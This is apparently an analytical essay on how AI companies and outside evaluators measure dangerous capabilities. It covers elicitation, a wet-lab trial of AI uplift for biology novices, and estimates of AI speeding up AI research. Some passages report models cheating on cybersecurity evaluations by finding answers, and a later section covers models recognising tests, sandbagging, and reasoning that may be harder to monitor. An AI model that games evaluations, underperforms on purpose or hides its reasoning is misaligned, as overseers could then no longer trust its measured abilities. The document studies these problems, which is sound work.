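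A score is normally a lower limit on ability. A model that solves 40% of the tasks can solve at least that many, and it might solve more if the testers tried harder. A lower limit is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but ruling one out requires an upper limit, a level that the model stays below however skilfully someone uses it.

Even the lower limit holds only if the model solved the tasks without cheating. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cybersecurity capability evaluations. A model that finds the answers online, or in a file the testers left behind, gets a score that overstates its ability.

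Testers can get closer to an upper limit by trying harder until the score stops rising. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) tested models on the same tasks with larger and larger compute budgets. On a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, but on cybersecurity tasks the scores kept climbing. If a score is still climbing when the test stops, it is only a lower limit. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of the upper limit, though a new tool or a better prompt could still raise it.

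The tasks also have to be hard enough. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR wrote that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5" with these tasks. It still judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because Mythos 5 had misread subtle instructions and chosen poor measures of success, its results fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic had supplied a little more evidence. METR said a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

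Three months later, METR gained confidence in its upper limit for Mythos 5.1 from a source it could not disclose. Outsiders therefore can't check part of the evidence that a rule-out claim most needs.

Some companies doubt a high score when the test is too easy. In a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for Anthropic's higher threshold for manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated. Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) that a company with a saturated test should treat the model as having crossed the threshold until it can show otherwise. "Inconclusive" is a fair description, but Mowshowitz is right that such a result can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

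### The choices that move a score

Anthropic took "several scores" for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only version to avoid refusals in red teaming, human trials and the automated CB-1 tests. It does not identify those scores in the text of its results.

**Prompts and tools.** Testers can ask a model to break a task into parts, give it a command line, or have several copies criticise each other's work. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research suggests that such techniques can match the improvement from using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

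Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, that a model may use. When AISI raised the cap from one million to ten million, performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25%. About 8% of its cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of ten million or more. AISI estimates that a model uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Models run out of tokens first on long tasks, so a tight cap hides the abilities that would worry people most.

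By that standard, Anthropic's limit of one million tokens may have been strict for the RNA task, which took people two to three hours. AISI's estimate comes from software and cybersecurity, so it may not apply to biology. But Mythos 5.1 did better in the version of the task with more time, more tokens and reports of earlier attempts. Its score under the tighter limits is therefore weak evidence that it could not match the best human.

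In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is fine when extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to account for spending.

**Number of attempts.** Testers often report pass@k, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the proportion of tasks a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so it could score 10% with one attempt per task or 65% with ten.

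Whether to report the best run or the average run depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works, so the best of ten is a fair measure. A novice with ten laboratory protocols can't tell which one is sound, and trying them all might take months, so the average is a fairer measure.

In a trial with people, the result depends partly on the participants' skill, because they do much of the elicitation. Anthropic's STEM fellows found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers from Mythos 5.1.

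**Further training.** Someone who downloads or steals a model can train it further for a particular task. OpenAI accounted for this by training its downloadable model to be as capable as possible in biology.

| Choice | What a report should state | Sign that something is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Which version took each test, and how often it refused | One general sentence about versions for a whole set of tests |
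| Prompts and tools | The tools provided and the prompts tried | "Where relevant", with no test named |
| Time and tokens | The limits, and whether scores were still rising at them | A single score with no budget |
| Attempts | The number of attempts at each task | A "pass rate" with no number of attempts |
| Best or average | Both figures | "Up to", or "achieved", with no spread |
| User's skill | Experience with the subject and with AI models, and hours of practice | "Experts" or "novices" with no description |
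| Further training | Whether testers trained the model for the task, and why not if they didn't | No mention of it for a downloadable model |

### A record that outsiders can check

The most practical standard for this is *Best Practice*, published in 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* asks testers to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. It also asks them to record how much reasoning they allowed the model, how they combined repeated attempts, and whether safeguards were on.

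It also guards against the opposite mistake of trying so hard on particular questions that the score comes out too high. Testers who try fifty prompts on the same questions will probably find one that suits those questions by luck. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With 100 questions, testers might explore with 4, refine their prompts on 71 and use the last 25 only for the reported score.

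This makes the score less precise. A score of 58% on 25 questions has a 95% interval of about 39% to 77%, roughly twice as wide as with 100 questions. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. A company with a short test might do better to refine its prompts on a different test of the same skill.

The guidance is for outside evaluators running automated tests. It does not cover red teaming or trials with people, which Anthropic mainly relies on for its CB-2 verdict, but a company could keep the same record for those.

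Companies fell far short of this standard in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports of that spring, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found all of them weak on listing elicitation conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) looked at eight companies later that year and found no mention of elicitation methods from five. OpenAI said it had used special training, prompts and supporting software where relevant, but did not say in which tests.

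Anthropic meets the standard for some tests of Mythos 5.1 but not others. For the RNA task, it gives the number of attempts, the time limit, the token limit and the equipment. For the VCT, it gives an average "across all trials" without stating in the text how many trials there were or how much reasoning it allowed.

### Do companies test too weakly?

In the June 2025 AI Lab Watch analysis, Stein-Perlman accused companies of reporting abilities "substantially—sometimes massively" below the true ones. In some tests the model lacked crucial tools, and in others it gave up early or put its answer in the wrong format, which a real user could easily fix.

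Stein-Perlman's clearest example comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI-research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman acknowledged that METR's scoring seemed complicated and that the cause of the gap had not been investigated, so some of it may come from scoring.

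Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised one set of scores from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted Meta's conclusion that its model was not dangerous in cybersecurity, but Meta's tests could not support that conclusion.

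A company can reply, with good evidence, that most people who misuse a model will be worse at using it than professional testers are. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, also suggests that its novices may have had trouble getting the models' full help. The European Union's code of practice partly supports the reply, since it calls for elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers.

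But the code also calls for state-of-the-art methods that minimise underestimation, and likely misusers are not all novices. AISI points out that they differ widely in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. CB-2 is explicitly about well-resourced teams. Novices can also improve quickly if someone skilled shares a good prompt or builds them a tool, and falling prices will make large token budgets affordable to more people. A company that rules out danger because users are unskilled is predicting that they will stay unskilled for as long as the model is available.

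The reply is a good reason to report both the best result that skilled testers could get from the model and the result that ordinary users got. For o3 on the VCT, the nearest pair of figures is 0.438 for the model alone and 0.277 for novices with a range of models. The first is more useful to someone worried about a capable team, and the second to someone estimating how much help a typical novice got in 2025.

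### One virology test, two implementations

Anthropic updated its software for the VCT so that newer models could use their settings for thinking and effort. It then published scores from both the old and new versions of the software for two models.

| Model | Old implementation | Updated implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 0.58 |

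Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the deviations between the two "to represent meaningful differences in CB-1 capabilities". That is reasonable for CB-1, because every score is more than double the expert average of 0.221.

But the update reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5, so the scores can't support a ranking. Anthropic still ranks the models, writing that Mythos 5.1 exceeded Opus 5 but fell short of Mythos 5. Those gaps are three points and one point, no larger than the changes Anthropic had just dismissed. A journalist could use the ranking to report that the new model knows less virology than its predecessor.

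If each score is a lower limit, the higher of a model's two scores is the better estimate of what it can do. That score is 0.59 for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5, though taking the higher score slightly favours lucky runs. Oddly, Opus 5 did worse after an update meant to let models use more of their abilities. Chance could explain this, or the new settings may not have suited Opus 5. Readers could judge which is more likely if they knew the number of runs and the settings for each score.

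The international guidance recommends numbering each version of a test, with a new main number when the design changes significantly. If Anthropic had labelled the scores "VCT 1.0" and "VCT 2.0" and run Mythos 5.1 on both, readers would be unlikely to compare scores from different versions by accident.

### The version the red teamers used

The experts who looked for weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 generally used an earlier helpful-only version. Testers normally choose such a version because it scores higher, but Anthropic suspects that this one made the model's weaknesses look worse. Anthropic relied on those weaknesses to conclude that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, so overstating them would favour that conclusion.

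Anthropic still relies on the results because it considers the earlier version representative and because similar weaknesses are "readily observed" in the released model. It is working on a remedy for future tests.

Some of Anthropic's other evidence supports this. Its own researchers used Mythos 5.1 extensively before release and found that it often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and that it failed to verify important claims. This closely resembles the poor calibration that the biologists reported. The researchers' findings are less helpful for judging whether the released model is equally short of new ideas in biology, another of the disqualifying weaknesses.

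Anthropic could measure the difference between the helpful-only and released versions by giving both a harmless task, such as the RNA task, which it ran only on the released version. If the helpful-only version did as well, readers would have less reason to discount what the experts saw. Anthropic could also repeat part of the crop-disease exercise with the released version to compare the two versions' ideas and judgement.

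Anthropic opens its summary of findings with the sentence "All the evaluations in this section were run on the final snapshot". It explains only two pages later that it used several versions, which readers could easily miss. A list of tests with the version used for each would have prevented the confusion.

### Before and after safeguards

Results from a helpful-only version show what could happen if safeguards failed, not what a member of the public can do with the released product. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish results from both before and after safeguards, and reports that most published only one.

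Their own experiment shows why. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both correctly answered 70% to 75% of a set of questions about hazardous chemistry. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%, a difference that did not appear in their knowledge scores.

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in cybersecurity that Anthropic had released. Fable 5.1 scores almost the same as the older Claude Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, because a filter passes the cybersecurity requests it detects to Opus 4.8. A reporter could therefore describe the new model as Anthropic's strongest in cybersecurity or as about as strong as an older one, and would need to name the version to make either claim clear.

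Results from testing a model without safeguards show how much depends on the safeguards working. Anthropic wrote in its card for Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This matters if someone steals the model or a trusted user abuses it.

Results after safeguards can change even when ability hardly does. Mowshowitz noticed that the rate of safe responses in long conversations about biological weapons fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1 when testers used the programming interface. In Claude's own app, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, the rate fell only from 92% to 89%, and the VCT scores would not have shown either drop.

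Tests of safeguards also depend on the testers' skill and effort. One outside team spent 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get around Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, without finding a general way to do so. This shows that the safeguards are hard to defeat, but a more skilled or patient team might succeed. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their participants had little difficulty getting information that could be misused from 2025 models, despite safeguards. Companies should therefore report the hours, skills and access of the people who tested the safeguards, just as they should for tests of ability.

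### Models that recognise a test

More time and better tools may not help if a model holds back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The international guidance asks testers to report any sign of this recognition alongside the results, and warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

Anthropic found examples of this in an early version of Mythos 5.1, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In one simulated conversation, the model spent months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody mentioned a test, but the tool's output described the conversation as a graded exercise. The model behaved well, so recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model is being deceptive. But counting how often a model mentions being tested will miss some cases. Mythos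 5.1 mentioned it about as often as earlier models did.

To look for sandbagging, Anthropic used another model to grade 500 randomly chosen transcripts from the automated CB-1 tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests. None scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. The only one that looked strange had collapsed into gibberish. If visible sandbagging had occurred in more than about 0.6% of the CB-1 transcripts, a sample of 500 would very probably have contained a case.

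That is reassuring about sandbagging that leaves traces in the text. But Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. The biology transcripts came from a helpful-only version, and the audit did not include the RNA and virus-shell tasks that the final version took. Anthropic called the audit "lightweight" and could strengthen it by running its translation tool on a sample of transcripts from every biology test and reporting how often the output referred to a test or to holding back.

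## Checking that the test resembles the real task

Testers can't directly measure whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because the test would require people to make them. Instead, they use proxy tasks, which are safer or smaller substitutes. However hard they try to get the model's best performance, the score is evidence about its help with weapons only if the proxy resembles the real work in the ways that matter.

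### Questions, plans and laboratory work

In a question set, the question writer has already noticed the problem and described it in the right technical terms. Writing a plan is closer to real work, because the planner has to decide what to do and in what order, but a grader still judges whether the plan would succeed. In a laboratory, an experiment can fail for reasons that no question mentioned, and the person running it has to notice the problem.

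Some newer on-screen tests more closely resemble laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI wanted to include the failed experiments and ambiguous images that tests built from published figures may miss. The model judges results it is given, so the tasks don't test whether anyone could produce those results in a laboratory.

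Sceptics think such tests leave out the main obstacle, a lack of tacit knowledge. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors, not from reading the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot with inexperienced staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also says that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. Someone who believes this will give little weight to any written test. For example, when Scale AI, which worked with SecureBio on Zhang and colleagues' trial, announced that years of study "can, in some cases, be approximated in hours" with a model, the blog post *Novice Uplift?* objected that the novices' accuracy was still only 17% and that all the work took place on computers.

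Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. A reader who agrees will distrust short laboratory trials instead, because a beginner who is clumsy in the first month may be competent by the sixth.

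The two sides distrust each other's proxies because they disagree about which skills an attacker needs. A written test can't settle that disagreement, and a laboratory trial can settle it only if it shows where people fail.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial of this kind so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

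The participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick the materials themselves. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The tasks used low-risk materials to model part of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed all three. Five people in the internet group did so, and four in the AI group.

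The completion rates for single tasks below come from Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the ratios come from the paper.

| Task | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
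| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value that would mean no effect. Because so few people completed the harder tasks, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. A journalist could therefore use the paper's results to report either that AI made novices a fifth less likely to succeed or that it made them 42% more likely. Both figures are compatible with no effect.

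The trial was too small to answer its main question well. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Finer measures favoured the AI group. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17.) These results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

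The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do each task separately. But participants could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after the eighth week, all of which a determined attacker could do. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect, and adds that this one directly covers only novices doing established laboratory work. It is therefore relevant to CB-1, while CB-2 would need a much harder trial with teams of experts.

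### Two readings of one null result

Some readers thought the result confirmed that hands-on skill is the barrier. The Connected Ideas Project, a newsletter, praised the researchers for testing people in a real laboratory because biology "isn't just text" but also sterile technique, muscle memory and timing. Others replied that the models of mid-2025 had been too weak to help.

The headline figures don't show whether novices failed because they lacked manual skill or because the model gave them bad advice. If they lacked manual skill, better advice would change little, and a company could rely on the trial for years. But if the advice was the problem, a better model could remove the barrier within months.

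The results for individual tasks don't fit the first explanation very well. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on recognising healthy cells by eye, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it, far more than the researchers expected. The AI group did worst relative to the internet group at assembling DNA, which begins with a choice made at a computer. The paper reports that the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials for this task.

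Other details support the sceptics. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that beginners learn more from watching a technique than from reading about it. Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Specialists had expected a different result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists among the forecasters predicted 30% and 40%, further off than anyone else. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn, though 17 is a small group.

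The surprise hardly changed what the forecasters thought about the danger. When 65 of them answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### What the notebooks showed

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reexamined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) concentrated on the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable method for joining them. A model with enough context should be able to make these choices correctly, and the notebooks show what each person chose.

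Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original researchers coded 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded, so most people seemed to have known what to do but failed to do it.

But many of the 56 had requested other pieces as well as the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded all 60 people by the pieces they used in their last attempt and found that 27 had used a wrong combination, including the four already coded as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. This left 29 people with a plan that could have worked.

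| AI group, DNA task | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a suitable method | Not coded | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among people who seemed to have a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

The number of successes and the overall success rate of 16% are the same in both columns, but the explanation for the failures changes. Under the original coding, 44 of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed appeared to have failed after making the right choice. Under the recoding, 31 of the 48 ended with a plan that could not have worked, so the other 17 must have failed later, most likely in the hands-on work.

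A participant could produce a wrong plan because the model gave bad advice, or because the participant ignored good advice or asked a vague question. In the transcripts, the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They also answered poorly written questions badly, so part of the problem was the novices' lack of skill at using them.

SecureBio was not neutral, since nine days earlier it had published Jia and colleagues' essay against relying on tacit knowledge, and Mak worked on both the essay and the reanalysis. But anyone with access to the notebooks could check the counts, so the reanalysis is easier to trust than another argument about what biology is like.

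### Why the rate is "as high as" 41%

Rodriguez and colleagues write that the success rate at the hands-on step "could be as high as 41%". The "could" matters because the 29 people who had a workable plan at the end are a selected group. Someone careful enough to catch a model's mistake is probably careful with laboratory equipment too.

The trial itself suggests that people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another. Nine people in the two groups together completed the core tasks, compared with the roughly four expected if success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus.

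Suppose Active Site had given a workable plan to the other 27 people originally coded as correct. If they had then succeeded as often as the 29, the success rate among all 56 would have been about 41%. If they had succeeded half as often, it would have been 31%, and if none of them could do the hands-on work, it would have stayed at 21%.

Judging people by their last attempt may also push the figure up. Participants could try as often as they liked, though those who succeeded had little reason to continue. Someone who chose the right pieces, made a mistake in the hands-on work and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having had a bad plan. Counting every attempt separately would show how often people made this switch.

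A reader also needs the same counts for the internet group, in which 14 of 76 people succeeded at the DNA task without a model. If the internet group chose the wrong pieces just as often, bad advice would explain why AI didn't help, but not why both groups did poorly. The original paper found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but it used the same loose definition of "correct".

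### What newer models change

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the mid-2025 models with models from 2026. The newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that had derailed participants, and they handle badly written questions much better. The researchers conclude that a future trial could find greater uplift.

This is good evidence against citing the 2025 trial to show that current models can't help a novice with this task, but it doesn't show how many novices would succeed with their help. A novice may misread a correct answer, ask a confusing follow-up question or trust an old video instead. They would also still have to do the work by hand, and up to 17 people with a workable plan seem to have failed at that stage.

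Better advice on assembling DNA would also leave the other core tasks as hard as before. Only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus. So even if everyone had assembled the DNA correctly, at most 18% of the group would have completed all three core tasks, unless the time they saved had helped them with the other tasks. That would still be a large increase from 5.2%. Another trial is needed to find out how much of that increase newer models deliver and whether they also help with the other tasks.

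As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with newer models. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected only 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They gave those forecasts before the reanalysis, and they may have overcorrected because their first forecasts were far too high.

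### When a result goes out of date

According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial. The paper appeared six months after the last session, and by then it no longer described the best models available. A company with days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it can't wait for an eight-week trial.

METR therefore proposes pooled trials about twice a year, which would show how far companies can trust the quicker tests they run on each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Once participants are in place, adding another model costs little. The harder part is finding a team, since the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. The proposal also depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a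 danger, which it can't do for a model that people have already downloaded.

How long a result stays useful before the next trial depends partly on how the researchers report it. Active Site put "Mid-2025" in the paper's title, which helps because readers can see that a summary such as "AI does not help novices in the laboratory" omits the date. A company that cites the trial should also name the models tested and say whether its own model is newer.

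The reanalysis also shows why researchers should publish how many people in each group reached each step, with an exact definition of every code. The paper lists the step "Requested the correct materials" but does not specify whether a request that also included wrong materials would count. A step called "Used only the correct materials in the final attempt" would have given readers a different view of what went wrong.

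A company could also say in advance when it will stop relying on a result. For example, it could stop after one year, or sooner if a new model correctly answers most of the participants' questions that the old models got wrong. Asking a new model the stored questions takes far less time than running a trial, so the company could do it before every release. This could show that an old reassuring result no longer holds, although it wouldn't measure uplift.

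It would also help to state how a new result would change the estimated risk. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks. The median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Before a trial, a company could publish how different results would change its own estimate.

The trial's figures for the AI group describe models that companies have already replaced, so they will go out of date sooner than the internet group's 6.6%. That figure measures what novices can do in eight weeks without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement, and later trials that use the same tasks can still compare their results with it.

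## Judging whether AI has doubled the pace of AI research

Anthropic can directly observe the research that worries it, because that research goes on in its own offices every day, whereas no company can try out a biological attack. Anthropic can count experiments, track how fast its models improve and question its staff. Yet in 2026 Anthropic and METR examined the same private figures and described them differently. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference in wording mattered because Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two.

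### Two ways to cross the threshold

Under the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic's models cross its AI-research threshold if they meet either of two conditions.

- **Replacement:** the models could do the work of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost.
- **Doubling:** progress runs at twice its earlier pace, for reasons likely tied to AI.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, sets out the doubling condition in more detail in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or some other input.

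Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, so it can cross the threshold before anyone measures one. The doubling is relative to the "fastest sustained rate" and not the average, which makes the condition harder to meet. The word "plausibly" makes it easier to meet, since AI only needs to be a credible cause. Cotra's summary gives no rule for handling uncertainty, so it is unclear whether an estimated speedup of 1.9 times that could easily be 2.2 counts as a doubling.

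A company could meet one condition without the other. Models that take over coding and routine monitoring might double the pace while people still choose every experiment. Models good enough to replace the researchers might not double it if the company had too few computers to run their experiments.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report explains changes to this threshold, and Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definitions were more detailed. Older verdicts, such as the one on Claude Opus 4.5, were therefore based on different definitions.

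### From task tests to staff surveys

For a while, companies could use short tasks to rule out automated research, because a model that can't repair a faulty training program in an afternoon can't replace someone who does that every week. A pass is harder to interpret, because real projects last weeks and someone has to decide what is worth trying. Once models pass most of the tasks, the test can no longer distinguish a useful assistant from a substitute for a researcher. METR had this problem with Mythos 5, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's own task tests were becoming saturated.

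A harder test would have to last about as long as the research it imitates. Asking staff is much quicker, and people who use a model every day see it handle work that no test includes.

To rule out the threshold for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic required a majority of the staff it surveyed to doubt that the model could replace a junior researcher. Greenblatt objected to this rule as well as to the biology trial for the same model. A majority is a low bar. If 51 of 100 researchers doubted that the model could do this and 49 thought it could, Anthropic could have ruled out the threshold, although most people would find that result alarming. The question was also about complete replacement, so a model that did most of a junior researcher's work and made everyone else faster could still get a unanimous "no".

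Anthropic also relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research was very low. METR reviewed the report in May and found the evidence inadequate to establish this. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR's other main objection was that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely, and that this could be dangerous too.

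METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In a small survey, one answer can change the verdict. In an invented example, five of ten researchers doubt that a model could replace a junior colleague, four think it could, and one leaves the question blank. Counting the blank as a doubt gives a majority of six to four, but if the tenth person thought the model could do the job, the vote would be tied. Even unanimous doubt among ten people is weak evidence, since as many as a quarter of similar researchers might still disagree.

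METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it was automating any of them. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. A journalist could accurately write "Evaluator backs Anthropic on risk" or "Evaluator finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate", and METR avoided much of this confusion by putting both judgements in its summary. METR later updated its review to take account of changes that Anthropic planned to make. It no longer objected to how the company presented the evidence, but it still thought that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

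### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and systems. Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed the threshold, though SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment".

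Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) mentioned the report's "signs of acceleration" in automated research but focused on other risks. That was a fair reading of the public version, because "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe a speedup of either 1.2 or 1.95, and readers had little reason to suspect it was 1.95.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was more specific, with Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

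Anthropic could reasonably argue that "less than two" was its honest best judgement if it believed that its estimate was too high. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by writing, "Our best estimate is just under two, and the true figure could be higher." This would have revealed no technical secret, and readers could still have accepted its verdict.

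In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it said it was "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

These judgements are compatible because the threshold is a warning about the pace of AI research, which can double while current models are still unable to cause a catastrophe. Someone who takes "crossed the threshold" to mean "dangerous" will think METR contradicted itself.

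### What METR estimated in October

METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day, covering a later period. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

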